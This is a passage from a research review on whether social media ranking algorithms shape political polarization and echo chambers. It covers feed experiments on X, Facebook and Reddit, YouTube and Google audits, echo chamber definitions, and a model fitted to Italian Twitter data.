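*Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (University of St. Gallen, 2026) suggests that opinions about current issues are easier to change than political identities, which may take longer than seven weeks to shift. Levy's results fit this less well, since feelings towards the other party changed in his experiment but opinions did not. Measuring only opinions or only feelings would have shown an effect in only one of these experiments.

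### Rankings that target hostility

In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues tested their idea that the tone of political posts matters more than which side they come from. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X installed a browser extension that reordered their ranked feeds. A language model checked political posts for eight kinds of content, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence, and marked those that contained at least four. The extension left feeds unaltered for three days, then changed them for a week. In one experiment it pushed the marked posts far down the feed, and in a second it added marked posts that agreed with the user's politics.

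Users who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals nearly reach zero. Anger and sadness changed by about 4 to 5 points while people were scrolling, but showed no detectable change in the survey afterwards. Almost three quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

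Removing hostile posts improved feelings towards the other party among people who already used X, so years of ranked feeds had not made those feelings permanent. Past exposure therefore can't fully explain why other changes to feeds had no effect on affective polarization.

The two changes to the feed also differed greatly in size. Before the change, users saw an average of about 17 marked posts a day. One experiment cut this by 91%, or roughly 15 posts a day, and the other raised it by 23%, or roughly 4 posts a day. An added post may therefore do more harm than a removed post does good, but the estimates of Piccardi and colleagues are too imprecise to settle this. Similarly, Nyhan and colleagues, who for ethical reasons only reduced like-minded content, note that increasing it might have a larger effect.

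A much longer experiment came out of a competition for alternative feed rankings that Stray organised. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani had earlier proposed studying what users engage with, see and think as a single loop. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report testing three winning rankings and two of their own on 9,386 people during and after the 2024 US election campaign. A browser extension changed participants' feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, for up to six months.

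| Ranking | What it did to the feed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar posts |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of each party |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to engage both parties |
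| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets with a range of leanings |

Pooled, the five rankings lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. All five estimates showed a reduction in polarization, but only those for Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic (0.042) and Add News (0.044) were statistically significant on their own. The pooled results showed no significant effect on support for partisan violence, empathy with the other party or knowledge of the news.

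The rankings also had little effect on how much people used the platforms. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. Users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both insert posts from accounts people don't follow, and Stray, Baker and colleagues suggest that these posts may have displaced ones people valued.

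These effects are close to earlier ones. The researchers estimate that Levy's experiment reduced affective polarization by 0.96 degrees, or 0.03 standard deviations. They also estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so a reduction of 1.5 degrees would reverse about two and a half years of that growth.

If a strong feedback loop had amplified the initial change, six months of treatment should have produced a larger effect than a week. The six-month effect was no larger than the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found after seven days. The comparison is loose because the rankings and samples differed and some of the treatments started late. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the usual feeds. Still, the comparison gives no sign that the effect keeps growing.

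### What randomising individuals leaves out

In these experiments, researchers changed the feeds of a few thousand people scattered across platforms with many millions of users. That design can miss effects that depend on everyone's feed changing.

One such effect spreads between friends. If a calmer feed makes the resident less hostile, she may post and share less hostile material, which could calm the people who follow her. An experiment that changes her feed but not her friends' feeds captures the direct effect on her, but misses the effect her friends would have on her if their feeds were calmer too. Stray, Baker and colleagues expect these network effects to increase the benefit, because related experiments found that less polarized users like and share less polarizing content.

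The arithmetic is the same as for loop gain. Suppose that a new ranking directly warms each user by 2 degrees, and that each degree of warming across the community warms its members by a further 0.3 degrees through what they post. An experiment on scattered individuals would measure 2 degrees, but changing everyone's feed would produce 2/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.9. If the further warming were only 0.05 degrees, the total would be about 2.1, and the experiment would miss only about 0.1 degrees. None of these experiments measured how much further warming each degree produces. Researchers can use models fitted to platform data to simulate changing everyone's feed, but they have to assume how people influence one another.

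People who write posts may also adapt. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, describes engagement ranking as a selection environment in which some messages are rewarded, people learn which ones spread, and the supply of information available to everyone gradually changes. For example, a councillor might notice that her careful posts about bus routes get four replies, while one mocking motorists gets four hundred. She might then write more posts mocking motorists, which would reach users in both the treatment and control groups.

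Comparing the two groups cannot detect this effect, because both see posts from the same supply. Even a chronological feed contains posts that people wrote to do well in ranked feeds. Clementson argues that weak effects on individual beliefs can therefore coexist with serious harm to the wider information environment.

His commentary is about misinformation. How far his argument applies to partisan hostility depends on what the ranking rewards. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that the political posts they marked as hostile got no more than moderate ones. This suggests that creators would learn to post about politics rather than to be hostile. However, Stray, Baker and colleagues cite other studies in which hostility towards the other side did attract more engagement.

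Rankings that look promising in experiments on individual users might also work less well once creators adapt to them, since these experiments give creators no reason to change what they post. If every feed rewarded compassion and curiosity, some creators would become more constructive, as Stray, Baker and colleagues hope. Others might learn to phrase their contempt in ways that a classifier labels as curiosity.

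The third omission is the effect of years spent on Facebook before the experiment. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't capture this, and they call for longer studies and studies of new users.

Researchers could measure some of these effects by randomising whole communities, so that friends and local creators experience the same change, but this is hard to do from outside a commercial platform. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes using open platforms such as Bluesky, where independent researchers can build and run their own feeds, apps and moderation services. If the members of a community agreed to use the same experimental feed, researchers could compare that community with others. Researchers would still need many communities, and people who choose Bluesky may differ from those who use Facebook.

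### The case for the null results

These gaps leave room for larger effects but are not evidence of them. Nyhan and colleagues offer simpler reasons why fewer like-minded posts made no difference. Political posts made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw, so perhaps three or four of the roughly 51 like-minded posts the treatment removed each day were political. People also hear about politics from television, friends and other websites, and in the middle of a presidential campaign most have already heard the arguments.

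Their null result is also more informative than one from a small study. None of 272 subgroup tests showed a significant effect, including those on people with more extreme views and people whose feeds had been especially like-minded. Nyhan and colleagues also found no difference by how long people had been on Facebook, although newer users should have reacted more strongly if long use had left people unable to respond. This is only partial evidence against that explanation, because even someone who had joined two years earlier would already have chosen most of her friends and pages.

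Later work has produced similar results. AdNews (2026), in *STUDY: Cutting misinformation on Facebook and Instagram changed nothing*, reported on an experiment that reduced content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% for more than 15,000 users over three months. The reduction had no measurable effect on belief in false claims, trust in mainstream media or polarization, even among people who had previously seen the most misinformation. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, followed two large panels of Americans without randomisation and found no significant link between using four major platforms and becoming worse at telling true claims from false ones.

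The positive results are small as well. The new rankings had an effect of 0.027 standard deviations on affective polarization. Nyhan and colleagues would probably have noticed an effect that large, since they put the smallest effect their sample could detect on this outcome at 0.019, although across all their outcomes they could rule out only effects of 0.12 or more. The results may differ because the researchers changed different things. Nyhan and colleagues demoted everything from like-minded sources, including holiday photographs, and cut uncivil content only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw. The experiments that reduced affective polarization changed the political material itself, by removing hostility or adding posts that people would not otherwise have seen.

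This is evidence against the idea that hearing mostly from like-minded people makes partisans hostile, at least over three months. It is weaker evidence against the tie loop, which works through choices that the Meta experiments left in place. But an explanation that attributes every null result to past exposure needs to make a prediction that could fail, and so far the main evidence that switching an algorithm on has lasting effects comes from one platform in one summer.

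Researchers could run such a test on new users by randomly giving them a ranked or a chronological feed when they join, then moving everyone to the same feed a few months later. If ranked feeds have lasting effects through the accounts people follow early on, the two groups should still follow different accounts and hold different opinions after the move. If feeds have little power to persuade, the groups should differ little at any point. The participants in all the experiments described here already used the platforms.

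## Audits, usage records and surveys

Experiments on live platforms measure the effects of changing people's feeds for a few weeks or months. Records of ordinary use cover far more people, sometimes over years. Researchers use these records to estimate how much of the narrowing in people's feeds comes from the algorithm and how much from users and their friends, and how many people are in echo chambers. But researchers didn't assign these feeds at random, so every estimate depends on an assumption about what people would have seen otherwise.

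### Friends, ranking and clicks on Facebook

The classic attempt to measure how much each factor narrows what people see came from inside Facebook. In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) studied 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles. For six months from July 2014, they recorded which political news articles users' friends shared, which of those appeared in users' feeds and which users clicked on. They scored each article by the politics of the people who shared it, and called it cross-cutting if it appealed mainly to the side opposite the reader's.

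Ranking made a cross-cutting article 8% less likely than an agreeable one to reach a liberal's feed, and 5% less likely to reach a conservative's. Among articles that reached the feed, liberals were 6% less likely to click on a cross-cutting one than an agreeable one, and conservatives 17% less likely, after adjustment for position. The last two rows of the table show the effect of these reductions in turn, assuming for simplicity that every article belongs to one side or the other.

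| Cross-cutting share of political news | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by friends | 24% | 35% |
| Shown in the feed | about 23% | about 34% |
| Clicked on | about 21% | about 30% |

Friends made by far the largest difference for liberals, while conservatives' own clicks mattered almost as much as their friends did. Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limited exposure more than algorithms did, but among liberals, ranking reduced it slightly more than clicks did.

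The stages are also less separate than they appear in the table. Facebook's ranking took account of the websites users had clicked on before, so part of the effect attributed to ranking reflects users' own earlier selective exposure. Friendships also partly reflect link recommendation. Messing, one of the three authors, later acknowledged in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (Messing, 2023) that the paper had ignored the possible influence of Facebook's friend suggestions. A division of this kind describes one pass through the feedback loop, so it cannot show how far earlier passes shaped users' friendships, the ranking or users' tastes.

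### Websites or single articles

A much larger study appeared to find a bigger role for the algorithm. In *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023) analysed aggregated data on 208 million American users during the 2020 election. They found high ideological segregation, which was greater in the posts users saw than in the posts they could have seen, and greater still in the posts they engaged with.

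The segregation index is 0 if liberals and conservatives read the same sources and 1 if they have no sources in common. The result depends on what counts as a source. If a thousand liberals watch a YouTube video mocking a Republican senator and a thousand conservatives watch one mocking a Democrat, the index is 0 when each website counts as a source, because everyone went to YouTube, and 1 when each page does.

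In a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (Messing, with a reply by González-Bailón and Lazer, 2023), Messing pointed out that ranking increased segregation when it was measured by website but made no meaningful difference when it was measured by individual page. He thinks one possible reason is that links to mixed sites such as YouTube and Reddit rank low on Facebook. Removing those links would raise the segregation index for websites even if nobody saw more partisan material.

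González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the average for individual pages hides opposing effects. Ranking increased segregation in what friends and followed pages shared, but greatly reduced it in what Facebook groups shared. It also increased segregation among the users most interested in politics, and enlarged a homogeneous cluster of news on the right. They could not explain the different result for groups. The two sides disagree more about whether an average near zero is the right summary than about the data.

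Messing also cited the experiment by Guess and colleagues, in which the ranked feed showed people less political content from like-minded sources than a chronological feed did. This does not contradict the finding for friends and pages, because the two studies used different baselines. González-Bailón and colleagues compared the ranked feed with everything a user could have seen, while Guess and colleagues compared it with a chronological feed, which gives the most space to whoever posts most often. If some of the resident's fellow campaigners post twenty times a day, a ranked feed could be more one-sided than her friends' posts as a whole and still less one-sided than the newest ones.

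Both measures of segregation depend on who reads an article, not on its content. If a conservative site and a liberal site publish the same news agency report, their audiences look segregated even though they read the same text. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, avoided this by training a language model on experts' ratings to score the slant of about a million articles that leading American outlets published in 2019. About 70% of the variation in slant was between articles from the same outlet. On Facebook, the gap in average slant between the articles Republicans and Democrats clicked on was 89% of the gap between the average *New York Times* article and the average Fox News article. Giving every article its outlet's average slant would have understated that gap between Republicans and Democrats by about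 a third.

Braghieri and colleagues found that 83% of the gap in clicks was already present in people's feeds. They also estimate that if feeds had reflected only what friends shared, the gap in exposure would have been at least 60% as large as it was. Together, these figures imply that friends' sharing could account for at least half of the gap in clicks, and people's choice of what to click on for about a sixth. Everything else, including the pages people follow and the ranking, could account for up to a third. This calculation is rough, but it is consistent with the older study's finding that friends are the largest single factor.

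A gap of this size may not require a feed. In a separate panel of web users, Braghieri and colleagues found that people who went straight to a news site's homepage read news that was only slightly less polarized than people who arrived from social media. Among direct visitors, the division came almost entirely from which outlets they chose, while those on social media also read different articles from the same outlets. Homepage visitors may be more partisan to begin with, so this does not show what Facebook's users would read without Facebook, but it does show that a similar division can arise when people choose their own news sites.

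### What people search for

Search engines have no network of friends, so it is easier to compare what the software offers with what the user picks. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, had several hundred Americans install a browser extension that saved the Google results on their screens around the 2018 and 2020 elections. They scored news sites from −1 (shared only by Democrats on Twitter) to 1 (shared only by Republicans) and compared the average scores for strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

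| Gap between strong partisans | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in their search results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results they followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news they visited online | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The gap in 2020 search results was about as large as the distance between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. Most of this small difference disappeared when Robertson and colleagues controlled for people's demographic traits and search terms, so there was little sign that Google tailored news to people's politics. This agrees with Leung and Urminsky's laboratory evidence that people can narrow their own results through their search terms.

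The gap in the results Google showed on screen was only 58% as large as the gap in what people followed in 2018, and 39% as large in 2020, compared with 83% for Facebook's feed. The measures differ, and Robertson and colleagues scored whole websites, so they would have missed any sorting within them. Still, the lower figures for Google make sense, because the resident's choice of friends has already shaped the list by the time she opens Facebook, whereas on Google more of the choosing happens after the results appear.

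*Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) measured how widely the visitors to each news site varied on a political scale from 0 to 10. The average variance was 3.59 among people who came through Google and 2.92 among those who did not. But a site's audience can become more mixed without any individual's reading becoming more mixed. If Google sends a few conservatives to a liberal paper once each, the paper's audience becomes more varied, while those conservatives still read almost nothing but conservative news.

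### Accounts that follow a rule

Usage records show what people clicked on but often not what the platform offered them. Researchers can fill this gap with an audit, in which an automated account, or bot, watches videos according to a fixed rule while software records every recommendation. For example, the bot might watch only far-right videos for a while and then always accept the top suggestion.

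Such audits of YouTube have found that blindly following recommendations leads to politically slanted videos. But Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, explain why this does not measure the algorithm's effect. Suppose that a bot with a far-right history accepts every suggestion, and 30% of what it then watches is far-right. If the person with that history would have chosen to watch 50% far-right videos, the recommender offered less far-right content than she wanted, even though the bot's result looks like amplification. Rigid bots can also watch a far narrower range of videos than any real user, in which case they receive recommendations that hardly anybody sees.

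Hosseinmardi and colleagues built the missing comparison from the desktop browsing records of a large American panel. They took 125 real viewing histories, 32 from people who watched centrist news and 93 from people with a far-right diet. For each one, four bots first watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed recommendations, by always taking the top suggestion beside the current video, picking at random from the suggestions beside it, or picking at random from the homepage. In symbols,

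preference = slant of the real user's videos − slant of the bot's videos,

so a positive number means that the person watched more partisan videos than the recommender would have supplied.

The differences were small for the centrists. For people with far-right viewing histories, all three rules led to less partisan videos than the person had watched, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003. Thirty more such videos would therefore widen it by 0.06 to 0.09, compared with a typical spread of 0.08 in scores across all videos. The gap did not change noticeably over the next 60 videos, so the bots did not move towards more extreme videos.

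In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching what a moderate user would watch. Within about 30 videos, the suggestions beside the video resembled those a moderate user would get, whether the bot had watched 30 far-right videos or 120. The homepage adapted more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still showed a few far-right videos after the bots had watched 90 moderate ones. At this step of the engagement loop, past viewing, unlike a list of followed accounts, therefore loses its influence fairly quickly.

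The experiment separates preference from recommendation more cleanly than any other so far, but what it counts as preference may include the effects of earlier recommendations. The real people had been using YouTube with its recommendations switched on, so what they watched next reflects both the suggestions they accepted at the time and tastes that earlier recommendations may have strengthened. Subtracting the bot's path removes only the effect of following recommendations from that point on.

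A second difficulty is that people do not choose videos at random. If six of 30 suggestions are far-right, a bot choosing at random will watch 20% far-right videos on average, while a committed viewer can choose one of those six every time. By the measure of Hosseinmardi and colleagues, the recommender is moderating her viewing, even though it suggested every video she watched. Whether she would have found as many far-right videos without it depends on how easily she could search for them or subscribe to channels that post them. Other studies suggest that this is fairly easy, since people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from elsewhere.

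The findings cover desktop viewing after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to recommend less borderline material. Nobody can now rerun the test on the earlier version. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which YouTube's recommendations did amplify far-right content. Different periods and different comparisons could each explain part of the disagreement.

### Rankings that reward anger

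The studies of Facebook, Google and YouTube are mostly about whether a platform shows people too much that they agree with. Audits of Twitter have found a different problem. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten posts in the ranked feeds of 806 American users in February 2023, along with the ten newest posts from the accounts they followed. The users then rated all the posts, mixed together, without knowing which feed each had come from.

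| Ranked feed compared with newest posts | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger that authors expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger that authors expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
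| Reader's wish to see such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

Users therefore wanted the political posts in the ranked feed less than those they would have seen in a chronological feed. What the ranking learned from their engagement differed at least partly from what they would have chosen on reflection.

Hostile posts can be part of an echo chamber or come from outside it, depending on their target. The resident hears an angrier version of her own side when a fellow campaigner calls motorists selfish, but she hears from the other side when a motorist calls cyclists a menace. The ranked feeds contained both kinds of post. Milli and colleagues also reordered each person's twenty or so posts by how much that person said they wanted to see them. This made the feeds less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely by removing posts from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while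 attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common.

So a feed built on what people say they want could be closer to an echo chamber than one built on engagement. Milli and colleagues caution that they had few posts to choose from, and that about half of those came from the engagement ranking. People might welcome civil posts from the other side if more were available. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided.

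The harm to readers' feelings may also be brief. Milli and colleagues asked readers about the other party immediately after each post, whereas Guess and colleagues found no change in affective polarization after people had used a different feed for three months. But if the ranked feed has led people to follow angrier accounts than they would have found for themselves, the newest posts from those accounts are angrier too, and comparing the ranked feed with those posts understates the effect of ranking.

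Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) extended this work to people's values in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, a short paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that made headlines in August 2026. In September and October 2024, they asked 715 American users of X about 19 values, such as tolerance and dominance, and scored the posts in each person's ranked and followed feeds on the same list. Posts from followed accounts tended to match a user's values, but the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with them, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). In an article for Stuff, the researchers add that the algorithm was most likely to promote posts about upholding tradition, following rules or keeping society safe.

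Their explanation is that the algorithm seemed to learn more from replies than from more common kinds of engagement, even though replies made up only 6.8% of interactions. People mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values, but replied to content that did not. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises this as users being more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That overstates the finding, because the mismatch appeared in replies, not in engagement generally.

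Epstein and colleagues write of "runaway feedback loops of increasing value misalignment", with Democrats affected most. Their study observed each feed over a few weeks without changing anything, so it cannot show that misalignment keeps increasing through such a loop. It would need to follow the same users and find that those who reply more get a growing share of posts that clash with their values. Epstein also raises a simpler explanation for the difference between the parties, which is that X may have more right-wing content. Democrats would then see more posts that clash with their values even if they never replied. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, in which the ranked feed showed Democrats more conservative posts, is consistent with both explanations.

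The platform's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has partly confirmed the role of replies. He told users that predicting replies had been the largest source of ragebait, and that X had since given these predictions fifteen times as much weight when the post came from a friend. He said this cut ragebait roughly tenfold. X has not published the figures behind this claim, but if he is right, the finding applies to an earlier version of the feed. The change may also have made feeds more like echo chambers, since friends are more likely than strangers to agree.

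### How many people live in an echo chamber?

In the friendship data of Bakshy and colleagues, the share of Facebook users living in an echo chamber depends heavily on how the term is defined. For the median liberal, 20% of the friends who stated their politics were conservatives. The figure was 9% or less for a quarter of liberals and 36% or more for another quarter. Conservatives' figures were similar. About a quarter of these users lived in an echo chamber if that means having fewer than one friend in ten from the other side, but about half did if it means fewer than one in five.

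In a 2021 comparison of several networks, Cinelli and colleagues found more segregation on Facebook than on Reddit. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) describes interactions on Reddit as mixed even among users with extreme leanings. One plausible reason is that people join a Reddit forum for its topic, whereas Facebook builds a feed around the people they know. Hartmann and colleagues point instead to Reddit's customisable recommendations. Comparing whole platforms cannot separate these explanations, because the platforms also attract different people.

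Even on one platform, results can depend on which kind of tie a study measures. Among the studies that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, one found segregation among Catalan members of parliament in the ties between them on Twitter, but not in their retweets. On Weibo, a Chinese platform, reposting promoted polarization while commenting fostered consensus. People repost what they want to endorse, but they comment for many reasons, including to object. Results can also differ by country when the kind of tie is the same. Another study in the review found segregation in who follows whom on Hungarian Twitter, but not on Polish Twitter.

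Whether the resident appears to be in an echo chamber depends on which data researchers use. If they looked at reposts, she would appear to be in one, because she reposts only fellow campaigners. If they looked at follows, she would seem somewhat more open, because she follows two councillors who oppose the scheme. If they surveyed her, they would learn that she also reads the local paper, watches the evening news and argues about parking with her father, and they would conclude that she is not in an echo chamber at all.

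Such differences help to explain why, in the review by Hartmann and colleagues, studies of ties reach different conclusions from studies of whole media diets. A cluster of like-minded users shows homophily, but it doesn't show that its members hear mainly one view. The two approaches also produce different findings about who is at risk. In surveys, such as one by Dubois and Blank, people who are more involved in politics are less likely to be in an echo chamber, while studies of platform records link heavier engagement with echo chambers. Both findings can be true if politically active people read widely but repost mainly their own side.

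*Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* explains that survey respondents exaggerate how much news they read because it sounds respectable, and that they find it hard to remember which sites they reached through a link. Browsing records avoid both problems but leave out television, conversation and often phone use. Exposure to both sides also does not show that people take the other side seriously, since someone may open an opponent's article only to mock it.

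The review's count of 76 supporting studies against 26 with little or no support does not measure the share of people in echo chambers, either. Hartmann and colleagues searched for papers that used the terms "echo chamber" or "filter bubble", but left "selective exposure" out of the search because it returned too many results. Researchers also studied Twitter and Facebook far more than other platforms, partly because the data were easier to get, and concentrated on the United States. Hartmann and colleagues warn that journals may prefer positive findings. Their conclusion that the evidence supports echo chambers overall is therefore sound only in the weaker sense that like-minded clusters are easy to find.

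In several datasets, the most one-sided news diets are rare. In the panel that Hosseinmardi and colleagues used, about 66% of viewing histories were almost entirely centrist in their news, and only about 1% were mainly far-right. Robertson and colleagues found that about 12% of their participants accounted for 90% of all visits to unreliable news sites. Some contact with the other side is also common. *Social Media Echo Chambers and Political Polarization* suggests that social media bring people news from weak ties, such as colleagues, relatives and acquaintances, who are less like them than their close friends are. An average over all users can therefore hide a small group that hears very little disagreement, and a community made up of that group could be an echo chamber even if most people on the platform are not in one.

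### Two people and one record

Once researchers have settled on a definition and found a like-minded cluster, they still need to know how it arose, and records of behaviour are a poor guide to that. For example, the platform's records might show that one member, Anna, posted in March in favour of closing the high street, that another member, Ben, followed her in April, and that Ben posted in favour of the closure in June.

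The dates fit three explanations equally well. Anna may have persuaded Ben, which would be influence. Or Ben may have wanted the street closed since a car nearly hit his daughter in January, followed Anna because he agreed with her, and posted in June because the council had opened a consultation. In that case the tie reflects homophily, and he would have posted without ever seeing her account. Or both may have watched cycling videos, and the recommender detected the similarity, recommended their accounts to each other and showed them the same campaign film.

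More data of the same kind would not settle the matter. Imagine thousands of people in Ben's position, some of whom followed a campaigner. Of those who did, 30% later posted in favour of the closure, compared with 10% of those who did not. It looks as if following a campaigner triples the chance of posting. But suppose that following has no effect at all, and that people who privately support the closure have a 40% chance of posting while everyone else has a 5% chance. If five in seven of the followers were private supporters from the start, and only one in seven of the others, then

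followers: 5/7 × 40% + 2/7 × 5% = 30%

others: 1/7 × 40% + 6/7 × 5% = 10%.

The records would be identical. This is a small case of the general result that Shalizi and Thomas proved.

The two explanations have opposite implications for the feedback loop. If Anna persuaded Ben, what people see changes what they think, and a different feed would have left him with a different opinion. If he already agreed with her, that step of the loop had no effect on him, and the platform only made their existing agreement visible. Every measure of homophily would give the pair the same score in either case.

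It would help to ask Ben for his opinion in February and to have records of what he saw, not only what he did. A survey can still miss whatever made him receptive, such as a new job near the high street. The surest way to separate the explanations is to randomize who sees whom, as Mosleh and colleagues did to study whom people follow back. To measure influence this way, researchers would have to assign accounts at random to people's feeds and ask those people some months later what they believed.

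## Models fitted to platform data

A mathematical model can simulate a change to everyone's feed, which experiments on scattered users cannot test, but researchers can choose settings that match no real community. Fitting the model to platform data limits that choice. Researchers find the settings that best reproduce what users of a real platform did, change the part of the model that represents the feed, and simulate the whole network again. The result is trustworthy only if the model correctly separates the platform's influence from its users' own choices.

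Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) make this separation explicit in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*. Their Exposure-Engagement model first estimates whose posts each user sees, then how likely the user is to retweet them. They fitted it to the Italian debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022, tracking news outlets, parties and politicians ("leaders") and the accounts that retweeted them ("users"). To compare consecutive months, they kept only leaders and users who were active in every month of a calendar year. The results therefore describe a small and very active core of 75 to 90 leaders and about 7,400 to 9,400 users, although as many as 370,000 users had retweeted the leaders in a single month.

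### From posts to retweets

For each user and leader, the model calculates

expected retweets = posts she sees × leader's share of those posts × her chance of retweeting one.

Nobody recorded which posts users saw, so the model estimates all three quantities from how often leaders posted and whom users retweeted the month before. Six parameters control the estimates:

- *Baseline viewing* is the number of posts that every user sees.
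- The *view-to-retweet ratio* is the number of further posts she sees for each retweet she made last month.
- *User selectivity*, α, sets how far her feed depends on the users whose retweets most resemble hers.
- *Preference reinforcement*, β, sets how strongly the feed favours those users' favourite leaders over others they also retweet.
- *Leader influence*, γ, sets how much more visible leaders become by posting more.
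- *Inertia*, δ, sets how her chance of retweeting a leader depends on the share of his posts she retweeted last month.

Suppose the resident retweeted 4 of a councillor's 16 posts last month, a share of 0.25. Her chance of retweeting one of his posts that she sees this month is 0.25 raised to the power δ, which is 0.25 if δ is 1 and 0.5 if δ is 0.5. If she retweeted none of his posts last month, her chance is zero for any δ.

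The fitted value of α was always above 1, so exposure depended mostly on a user's own history and the people most like her. The other three exponents were below 1, so a leader who posted twice as often, for example, became more visible, but less than twice as visible.

### How well the model fits

Pisani and colleagues compared their model with persistence, the assumption that every user retweets every leader as often as in the month before. The model's predictions were closer to the real retweets in 54 of 55 months. The exception was March 2020, when Italy's first Covid-19 lockdown began.

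Beating persistence is a fairly easy test. Pisani and colleagues refitted the six parameters for each month, using that month's retweets, while persistence has no parameters to fit. Six parameters are too few to fit more than half a million pairs of users and leaders individually, but they can correct for a general rise or fall in activity. The result therefore doesn't show that the model needs its recommender.

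Pisani and colleagues also checked three properties of the whole network. User engagement is the average number of retweets. Attention diversity is the effective number of leaders a user retweets, divided by the total number of leaders and averaged over users. If a user splits ten retweets equally among five leaders, the effective number is 5, but if she gives six to one leader and one to each of the others, it is 2.5. Segregation is the modularity of a network that links leaders who share an audience.

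| Property | Correlation with real data | Simulated change for a real change of 1 | Simulated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| User engagement | 0.86 | 0.82 | Too low |
| Attention diversity | 0.85 | 0.56 | Too low |
| Segregation | 0.61 | 1.20 | Too high |

The model tracks segregation least reliably, and the estimate of 1.20 has a confidence interval of 0.47 to 1.93. Some of the agreement in all three rows probably comes from persistence, because each simulated month starts from the real retweets of the previous month.

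The errors in level probably arise because a simulated user can stop retweeting a leader but can't start retweeting a new one, so the network can only lose connections. Pisani and colleagues therefore rely on differences between simulations instead of the levels themselves.

### Changing everyone's feed

The simulations tested two interventions that change how users respond to misinformation. Prebunking teaches people to recognise manipulative techniques before they encounter them, and accuracy prompts ask people to consider whether something is true before they share it. The effect sizes came from earlier experiments. If a user had a 30% chance of retweeting an untrustworthy leader's post, prebunking would reduce it to about 24% and accuracy prompts to 27%.

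Two other interventions change the feed. One imitates the chronological feed in Gauthier and colleagues' X experiment by showing each user only leaders she retweeted the month before, in proportion to how much they post. Pisani and colleagues designed the other to improve all three properties. It halves α and γ, which gives more weight to users unlike the one viewing the feed and reduces the advantage of posting often.

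| Intervention for all users | Retweets per user | Attention diversity | Segregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prebunking | −1.6 | −0.001 | No clear change |
| Accuracy prompts | −0.3 | −0.0002 | No clear change |
| Chronological feed | −1.5 | +0.012 | −0.11 |
| Designed feed | +3.8 | +0.001 | −0.01 |

The chronological feed reduced engagement modestly, given that users averaged between 11 and 52 retweets a month. It increased diversity by about one effective leader per user. Its effect on segregation would be equivalent to reducing the share of ties within groups from 80% to 69% in a network of two equal groups. Segregation fell in every simulation when all users had the chronological feed, and in 86% of simulations when a random 10% of users had it.

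The designed feed raised engagement, but it increased diversity and reduced segregation only about a tenth as much as the chronological feed did. It reduced segregation in 76% of simulations.

Pisani and colleagues conclude that, for these interventions, changing what people see does more for the structure of the debate than changing how they respond. The comparison was uneven, as they partly acknowledge, because prebunking and accuracy prompts slightly reduced retweets, and only those of untrustworthy leaders, while the chronological feed replaced the ranking of every leader's posts.

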